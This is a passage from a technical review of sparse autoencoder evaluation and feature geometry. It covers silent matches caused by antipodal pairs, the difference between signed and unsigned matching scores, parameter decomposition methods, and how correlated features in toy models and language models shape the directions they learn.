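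The matching rule can produce a silent match even when two opposite features each have their own atom. Suppose that features 1 and 8 are exactly opposite, with one atom 1 degree away from feature 1 and another 2 degrees away from feature 8. The atoms' unsigned cosines with the line the features share are 0.9998 and 0.9994, so the first atom is the best match for both features. Feature 8 then seems to have a silent atom, although the second atom responds to it. This will happen more often the closer the two features are to exactly opposite, and better training will not prevent it.

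Finding the atom with the largest positive cosine with feature 8, or listing the atoms that are active when only feature 8 is present, would tell the two explanations apart. Bal records the sign of every match but reports neither check for feature 8 or feature 5. The SAE may rebuild feature 8 from several atoms, none of which points along it. But SAEs can learn atoms that point in opposite directions, since *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* describes such pairs among the frequently active atoms of SAEs trained on language models.

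Another experiment in the audit also leaves the question open. Bal gave atom 78 a negative activation, which raised the toy model's output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in its other outputs. Bal infers that one can steer feature 8 through an atom that can't be used to monitor it. But the SAE never produces negative activations. The intervention adds a vector along feature 8's direction, which would raise feature 8's output whatever the SAE had learned.

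All five silent matches in the re-run involve antipodal pairs, two in one SAE and three in the other. But the matches come from only three lines in a single toy model, with one seed for each SAE. Bal acknowledges the single run and seed, and regards the pattern as systematic only within that run.

### Signed and unsigned matching

Whichever explanation is right for feature 8, an SAE that has missed half the features can still get a perfect score under the unsigned cosine. For example, an SAE with two atoms might be used to recover two features stored on one line, in the directions +1 and −1. Each score below is the average cosine after pairing each feature with a different atom.

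| Directions of the two atoms | Unsigned score | Signed score | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 0 | Only the first |

The second SAE has two copies of one atom and cannot represent the second feature. Requiring a different atom for each feature doesn't expose the error, because the spare copy can be matched to the missing feature when sign is ignored. With 50 perpendicular antipodal pairs, an SAE that duplicates one atom on every line would get a perfect unsigned score while missing 50 of the 100 features. Its reconstructions would reveal the problem, because they would explain only about half the variance.

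Ignoring the sign makes sense for methods that allow negative activations, because reversing an atom and all its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The sign matters in a ReLU-based SAE, because reversing an atom changes which vectors the SAE can reconstruct. For features that are never negative, the atom should point in the same direction as the feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's direction-recovery score has the same weakness, but this matters little in SynthSAEBench because its random feature directions barely overlap. A duplicated atom would score 1 for its own feature and typically no more than about 0.15 for the one it replaced. An SAE is also unlikely to learn the reverse of a random feature direction, since the data seldom contain vectors that point that way. Signed and unsigned scores would therefore be nearly the same, and someone who tested only on random directions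 would have no reason to notice the difference.

Reusing the score on learned directions is risky. Even in 8 dimensions, a set of 22 random directions has only about a one in ten chance of containing a pair with a cosine below −0.90, while Bal's trained model contains three pairs at or below −0.999.

SynthSAEBench's F1, which scores atoms as detectors, partly protects against this error. In the example with two copies, both atoms are equally close to both features. If the software assigns one copy to each feature, the copy assigned to the second feature gets a very low F1. If it assigns both to the first feature, both get a high F1. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measure uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of atoms, which falls to one half in this case. Catching the error reliably requires reading the two scores together or keeping the sign.

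### Atoms between the true directions

An earlier test on a learned arrangement found a failure that the cosine score does detect. The blog post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used two sets of two features, here labeled A1 and A2, and B1 and B2. Every input contained exactly one feature from each set, chosen at random. A toy model with two hidden dimensions stored A1 opposite A2 and B1 opposite B2, on perpendicular lines. Each feature was present in half the inputs, which is not sparse, but opposite features never occurred together and so never cancelled.

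SAEs trained on this model's hidden vectors mostly put their atoms on the diagonals, each representing a combination such as A1 with B1. Changing the learning rate and the sparsity penalty, each over a hundredfold range, did not reliably fix this. Penalising overlap between atoms did not reliably fix it either, because the four diagonal atoms are as far apart as the four true directions.

The usual explanation for the diagonal atoms is the penalty on the sum of the activations. If both features present have the value 1, reconstructing the vector takes two activations totaling 2 with the true atoms, but only one activation of 1.41 with a diagonal atom. This can't be the full explanation, because the SAEs in the blog post learned the diagonal atoms even more cleanly when the two values varied independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In that case the diagonal atoms have a much smaller advantage,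 with an average total of 0.94 against 1 for the true atoms.

In another version, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. If the feature values are independent, the average total activation is 0.63 for the true atoms and 0.77 for the diagonal ones, so the sparsity penalty favours the true atoms. The SAEs found the true directions more often, but still not consistently, so training can evidently settle on a worse dictionary even when the penalty favours the right one.

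This failure does not require antipodal pairs. Two perpendicular features that always occur together would give the same totals of 2 and 1.41 without superposition, so a test with perpendicular planted directions could show it just as well. The result is still relevant to feature 8, because the four diagonal atoms form two opposite pairs, which shows that these SAEs can learn a separate atom for each end of a line.

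### Counting features without matching them

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used the geometry learned by toy models to test a measure of how much superposition a layer contains. They trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999 and each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. They then trained a 40-atom SAE on 10,000 hidden vectors from each model.

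The measure starts from each atom's share p_i of the total activation across all inputs and converts these shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

If four atoms are equally active and the others never are, F is 4. If one atom accounts for nearly all the activation, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of hidden dimensions gives the amount of superposition. Across the 100 models, this amount correlated at 0.94 with a reference value that Bereska and colleagues calculated by applying the same formula to W. Adding up squared lengths, as Elhage and colleagues did for the toy model, worked badly on the SAE's weights, giving between 0.1 and 0.7 features per dimension when the correct range was 1 to 4.

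An SAE can give a good estimate of F without finding the right directions. For two perpendicular antipodal pairs whose features are equally active, the true atoms give F = 4, but so do four atoms rotated by 45 degrees, none of which matches a feature. The SAE with two copies of one atom misses one feature of an antipodal pair, yet it gives the correct count of 2 as long as the copies are equally active. A correlation can also be high when the estimates are consistently too high or too low. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than as a literal count of features.

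### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition methods recover learned toy directions very accurately, but they use different information from dictionary learning. They split a network's weights into components, aiming for each input to use only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested its method, APD, on toy models with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10 dimensions.

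In the toy model, each column of W matters only when its feature is present, because otherwise the input multiplies that column by zero. Each ideal component is therefore a matrix with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. APD uses three losses to find these components. The first makes the components add up to W. For the second, APD estimates which components matter most for each input, keeps only those, and penalises any change in the network's output. The third favours low-rank components, whose columns span few directions. An ordinary matrix factorisation such as singular value decomposition could not find the five components of a pentagon, because it produces at most as many components as the matrix has dimensions, in this case two.

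*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the second and third losses. SPD uses only rank-one components, each with columns that are all multiples of one direction. Small networks learn to predict how important each component is for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each component by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and trains the components so that the output still matches the original. A penalty pushes the predicted importances towards zero, so a component keeps a high importance only if removing it would change the output.

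The next table gives the average cosine between each column of W and the matching column of the best component, along with the average ratio of their lengths.

| Method | Features and dimensions | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 5 in 2 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| APD | 40 in 10 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| SPD | 5 in 2 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| SPD | 40 in 10 | 1.000 | 1.01 |

APD's components are somewhat too short, much as the activations of an SAE with a penalty are too low. APD was also fragile in the smaller model, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the strong interference between five features in a plane. SPD needed less tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 components for the pentagon, and the 15 it didn't need shrank almost to zero. In the SAE tests, by contrast, spare capacity made it easier to reach a low error with the wrong directions.

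The cosines in the table are signed, and the score compares column 8 of W only with column 8 of a component, so a component for feature 1 can't score well on feature 8 just because the two directions lie on one line. An SAE receives only the hidden vectors, so it has no column labels to show which feature a direction belongs to. Parameter decomposition uses the weights and the inputs, and in a toy model the columns of W already are the feature directions. The near-perfect cosines from parameter decomposition show that sparse inputs are enough to separate the columns, but they don't imply that an SAE could find the same directions from h alone.

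The score can also be perfect when nothing has been separated, because a single component equal to the whole of W would get a cosine of 1 and a length ratio of 1 for every feature. The plots of the pentagon's individual components rule this out, since each of the five contains one direction. A rank-one component can't hold two of the pentagon's columns of W, because no two are parallel, but it could hold both columns of an antipodal pair, with opposite signs. SPD's penalty would slightly favour this merged component, because it counts only once when both features are active. A toy model of antipodal pairs would therefore be a harder test of separation than the pentagon.

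*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) also decomposes a toy model with five features in two dimensions. The method looks for directions in weight space along which a small change affects the outputs for some inputs but leaves most others alone. It found five components almost exactly parallel to the five feature directions, though some pointed the opposite way. An unsigned comparison is appropriate because the sign of a component is arbitrary in this method, since the weights can change in either direction along a line. The components left 19% of the target unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues link to interference when several features are active together.

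Checking a few random combinations of removed components can also miss harmful ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 successor to SPD that searches for harmful combinations. Even after training with this search, 320 more optimisation steps could find ways to change the network's output drastically by removing supposedly unimportant components.

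## Correlated features and the evidence from language models

The regular polytopes appeared mostly in toy models with independent features, but features of text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions a goalkeeper is likely to mention a penalty and unlikely to mention a soprano. If such correlations change the learned shapes, antipodal pairs and pentagons may be the wrong alternative to compare with random directions.

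### Features that are active together or exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of dependence. In a correlated set, a single random draw determines whether all the features are zero or all are active, but their values when active are still independent. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are zero with probability S, and otherwise exactly one of them, chosen at random, is active.

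With two hidden dimensions, the trained models generally placed correlated features at right angles if there was room, close together if space was tight, and along a single direction if it was tighter still. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap negatively, ideally as antipodal pairs.

The ReLU explains much of this. It can remove interference from the readout of an absent feature, but not from the readout of an active feature, because that readout should be above zero. Overlap is therefore most harmful between features that are often active together.

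Two features in one dimension show when merging becomes the better choice. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p and that both are active with probability q. With equal importance, zero biases and values uniform between 0 and 1, the expected losses are:

- antipodal pair: q/3
- both features on the same direction, each with squared length 1/2: p/3 − q/4
- one feature dropped: p/3

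The ratio q/p is the chance that one feature is active when the other is. The antipodal pair has a lower loss than merging when this ratio is below 4/7. For independent features the ratio equals p, so the threshold is p = 4/7, as in McGrath's calculation, and merging has the lower loss only when features are dense. With correlated features, merging can have the lower loss at any sparsity. If the two features are always active together, merging has a quarter of the antipodal pair's loss. If they are never active together, q is zero and the antipodal pair has no loss.

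The regular shapes therefore suit mutually exclusive features better than independent features. Chen and colleagues isolated the polygons by allowing only one active feature per input, in effect treating all the features as one anticorrelated set.

Correlation can also determine where each feature goes without changing the shape of the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with three hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of three features. Training often produced an octahedron in which each antipodal pair contained one feature from each set. Features in the same set were therefore perpendicular and did not interfere. In a larger model with two correlated sets, features overlapped across the model as a whole, but those within each set were nearly perpendicular.

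In another experiment, a model with two hidden dimensions had six features in three pairs, and the two members of each pair were always active together. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the members of each pair moved closer together until the model stored mainly their sum and lost the difference between them. In the densest cases, the solution was the same as principal component analysis.

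### Interference that helps

The correlations in these experiments are simple, and the model usually has to limit the damage from interference. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that interference can improve the reconstruction when features have the richer correlations of real text.

Suppose two words always occur in the same passages, and each feature is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. A model can store both features along one direction, giving each a vector with squared length 1/2. When the words are present, each readout gets 1/2 from its own feature and the missing 1/2 from interference by the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1.

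The same thing happens with many features if their values vary together in at most m independent ways. The readout of feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is

|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j

Without a ReLU, the best W^T W projects the data onto its top m principal components. If every input already lies in the space they span, the projection leaves it unchanged, so the readout of feature i equals x_i. This readout is |W_i|² x_i plus the interference from other features, so the interference must equal (1 − |W_i|²) x_i. It is zero when the feature is absent and makes up the difference when the feature is present. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

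A model that uses constructive interference also needs much smaller weights. The squared lengths of its feature directions are the diagonal entries of a projection onto m dimensions, so they add up to m. A model that uses the ReLU to filter out interference needs a squared length of about 1 per stored feature, or about n in total if it stores all n features. Weight decay therefore favours constructive interference.

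Real word counts fit only roughly into m dimensions, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU and a negative bias can suppress it, and a single model can use both mechanisms.

### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 on/off features arranged like the months of the year. Each input has a position on a circle, and features near that position are likely to be active. They trained the toy model with and without the ReLU, using different numbers of hidden dimensions.

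| Hidden dimensions | Arrangement learned with the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Circle, as in the linear model |
| 6 to 10 | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | Nearly perpendicular directions |

The change at six dimensions fits the limit on how many features can avoid positive overlap. In m dimensions that limit is 2m, reached when the features form antipodal pairs, so 12 features need at least six dimensions. With fewer, some features must overlap positively, and the model puts those overlaps between features that are often active together.

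The antipodal pairs are more surprising, because these data are not sparse. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, about 4.3 of the 12 features are active on an average input. But by my calculation, when one feature is active, the feature opposite it on the circle is active only about 1.5% of the time, compared with 36% if the two were independent. Pairing opposites therefore causes very few cancellations, so antipodal pairs work at a density where they would perform much worse without these correlations.

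### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues built features from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and divided the text into overlapping chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each feature is 1 if its word appears in the chunk. They then trained the toy model on about 1.6 million such inputs.

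With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and personal names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight size. The evidence is mainly visual and comes from UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. Two similar methods gave the same result.

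In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the 12 month directions formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear in the same chunks, and the principal components of the raw data form the same circle. This projection shows that part of the geometry is circular, but not how much of each month's direction lies in the plane of the circle.

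Individual words give more direct evidence of constructive interference. When "Christmas" is the only word present, its readout is about 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raise it. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the other words in the sample improved its reconstruction. When related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU keep the "Christmas" readout low. If all the months are present, their contributions nearly cancel.

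This does not mean that most words rely on constructive interference. Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a linear decoder could recover from a model with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of half the word's variance. It recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. About 5,400 words presumably missed the threshold with either decoder. Some of the 522 may not rely on constructive interference either, because a frequent word with almost its own dimension would also be easy to recover linearly. Their definition of linear superposition requires only that a direction have non-zero overlap with another.

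Words still clustered by meaning when the model explained less than 30% of their variance, so a sensible position in a cluster doesn't show that the model stores a word well. A model can place a rare medical term among other medical terms without being able to recover whether that particular term was present.

### When activity and directions don't match

Training makes the overlap between two feature directions depend on how often the features are active together. A generator that adds correlations to a random dictionary lacks this relationship. SynthSAEBench, for example, draws its directions without regard to its feature trees. This could make the test easier or harder, depending on how a trained network would have represented the same features.

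| Features | Learned arrangement | Likely effect of using random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Often active together, enough room | Perpendicular | Slightly harder |
| Often active together, little room | Close together or merged | Easier |
| Never active together | Antipodal, or another shape with negative overlap | Harder for a simple encoder |

In the first case, random directions add interference that a trained network would avoid. For example, suppose ten features in 768 dimensions are always active together with the same value. If their directions are random, the other nine add noise of about 11% of that value to each feature's readout, but they would add none if the directions were perpendicular.

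In the second case, the random dictionary keeps apart features that a trained network would place close together. Suppose an SAE uses one atom halfway between two directions of length 1 with overlap c. If both features are active, with independent values uniform between 0 and 1, the atom can reproduce the part of the input along its own direction but not the part along the difference between the two directions. The average squared error is then (1 − c)/12, which is about 0.083 for nearly perpendicular random directions and 0.017 for an overlap of 0.8. Separating the two features therefore reduces the error about five times as much when their directions are random. As a result, a test with random directions could make an SAE look better at separating correlated features than it would be on a crowded network.

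Merging can still occur when feature directions are random. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that if two atoms are active on the same inputs with the same strength, replacing them with one atom along the sum of their directions gives the same reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty, whatever the angle between them. If two features always have equal values, no method can separate them from the activation vectors, and it is debatable whether they should count as two. Shi and colleagues note that a method designed to find separate directions for correlated properties may treat their merging as a failure, even though merging worked well for the network.

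In the third case, the learned arrangement no longer has its main weakness, which is that the two features in an antipodal pair can cancel when both are active. In the earlier example with 20 active features, this happened in 12% of inputs. If the two features in each pair were never active together, it would not happen at all, and an ordinary SAE encoder could read every feature exactly. With random directions, each active feature would still disturb the readouts of many others.

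A test could avoid the mismatch by taking both the activity and the directions from the Wikipedia model. Prieto and colleagues suggest this as future work. The scoring would need care because the toy model stores many of the 10,000 words poorly, and an SAE should not be penalized for missing a word that the model barely represents.

### Token directions in language models

We need experiments to determine which of these cases is typical of language models. Theory alone does not even guarantee that feature directions are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that different features can lie along almost the same direction and still be linearly readable. This is impossible only if the feature directions and the probes that read them all have lengths close to 1.

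Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Their directions are rows of the model's weight matrices, so they are easy to measure without an SAE. Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps between token directions in the output layers of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, although the results were too noisy for them to fit a line.

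As in their toy models, this average barely distinguishes learned directions from random ones. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the average for a tight frame is only 1.5% below that for random directions. If every token had an exact opposite and the directions were otherwise random, the average would be only about 1.5% above that for random directions. Liu and colleagues also used absolute values, which removes the sign. They applied the better test, which compares the spread of overlap sizes with that of random vectors, only to the toy models.

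In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the signed cosines between the input directions of tokens in dozens of open models. The models fell into two groups. In one, mostly smaller models that use the same matrix for input and output, the average cosine was well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. In the other, the cosines clustered tightly around zero, much as they would for random directions, but the distribution was shifted slightly above zero and had a longer positive tail, which came from related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

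These departures from randomness suggest clusters, but they do not rule out antipodal pairs. The average overlap among 50,000 directions cannot be below −0.00002, so any visible shift in the average must be positive. 50,000 tokens also form about 1.25 billion pairs, of which at most 25,000 could be separate antipodal pairs. These would make up 0.002% of the distribution, too little to see in an ordinary histogram. Finding them would require checking the most negative cosine for each token.

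The positive tail also shows a limit of the toy model. Exactly one token occupies each position in a text, so tokens are mutually exclusive features at the input layer. If a language model were trained only to reconstruct which token was present, training would not favor placing "cat" near "cats". The model presumably places them close together because the two words lead to similar predictions. Guha uses token directions as a stand-in for feature directions, but acknowledges that this is a hypothesis.

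### Circles and co-occurrence

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle of months without a sparse toy model. The explanation starts from word embeddings, which assign each word a direction based on how often it occurs near other words. A table records how often each pair of words occurs together compared with the frequency expected by chance. If the embeddings have enough dimensions and the table meets a technical condition, each entry equals the overlap between the two words' directions. The overlap is then positive for words that occur together more often than expected by chance and negative for words that do so less often.

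How often two months occur together in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. A co-occurrence table with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. The strongest sine and cosine place the months on a circle, and weaker ones with higher frequencies add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a large language model.

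The circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, as long as the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, also depend on the time of year and still carry the seasonal information. So the arrangement of a few features can depend on their correlations with much of the vocabulary. A generator that specifies only the correlations among the months would leave these out.

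Twelve evenly spaced months form a regular polygon, so the shape alone does not show how it arose. In the toy model's pentagon, spreading out reduces interference between independent features, and any feature can occupy any corner. In the circle of months, neighbouring months are words that often occur together. Prieto and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which a network needs the circle for a calculation. They trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, and it placed the numbers on circles although no pair of numbers was correlated in the data. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine directions for the numbers, but fell to 3% when they removed only those directions.

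### Directions that an SAE has estimated

Tokens are only a small part of what a language model represents, and researchers have to estimate the directions of most other features, usually with an SAE. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier studies in which SAE features in language models formed clusters of related meanings. Consistent with those studies, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that atoms closer in direction tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

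*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) compares the dictionary of an SAE for the vision model DINOv2 with a random dictionary and with one spread as evenly as possible. The SAE's atoms were less evenly spread than random directions. Most overlapped weakly, but some formed tight clusters, and a few pairs were nearly antipodal. These pairs included atoms for vertical and horizontal lines, and for white and black shirts. However, the overlap between two atoms was only weakly correlated (0.28) with how often they were active together, so co-activation accounted for about 8% of the variation in overlap, much less than one might expect from the Wikipedia model.

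It is hard to know how much of this comes from the network rather than from the SAE. *Into the Rabbit Hull* notes that an SAE lowers its reconstruction error by assigning more atoms to regions where the activations vary most. This alone would crowd some atoms together. The sparsity rule may also weaken the link with co-activation, because two similar atoms rarely need to be active on the same input.

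Changing the SAE can change the measured geometry considerably. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the overlaps between features for words starting with "a" or with particular pairs of letters such as "ab". The median cosine between 22 such features was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 atoms, which looks like a loose cluster, but 0.008 in one with 131,072 atoms, which looks like a set of nearly perpendicular directions. The two SAEs also allowed different numbers of active atoms, so dictionary size may not be the only cause.

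Using SAE directions to decide how to test SAEs is therefore circular. Planting them in a synthetic dictionary would build the first SAE's errors into the supposed ground truth. Choosing an SAE that scores well on a language model doesn't solve this, because the largely frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also scored well, and the overlaps between their directions would mostly reflect their random starting point.

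### Antipodal pairs in language models

Antipodal atoms do occur in SAEs for language models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied atoms that are active on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They compared each atom with the atom most nearly opposite to it in both the encoder and the decoder, and scored the pair on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite. Most atoms active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

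These atoms reflect something in the language model. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the frequent atoms from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, the new SAE learned almost no frequent atoms. Removing an equally large set of less frequent atoms did not have this effect.

But a pair may represent one quantity, rather than two features that share a line as in the toy model. SAE activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite atoms to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some of the frequent atoms track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is naturally a single quantity. In other pairs, the meaning of each atom changed with the text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. These pairs are also highly active,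 whereas the features that favour antipodal storage in the toy model are sparse.

Sparse features could form antipodal pairs that an SAE does not reveal. If Bal's disputable reading in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* is right, and an SAE learns only one atom per pair, searching for opposite atoms would miss the pairs that the toy model predicts.

Any larger shapes in a dictionary would be easy to spot. In 768 dimensions, the overlap of −0.5 between corners of a triangle is about 14 times the typical size of a random overlap, so even one triangle would stand out among millions of random pairs. Prieto and colleagues mention work on language models in which the members of a category form polytopes, but they distinguish these from the regular polytopes in the 2022 toy models. To show that a triangle of atoms had the same origin as the toy-model polytopes, researchers would also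 have to check that its three features were sparse and rarely active together, and that each atom responded to a separate feature.
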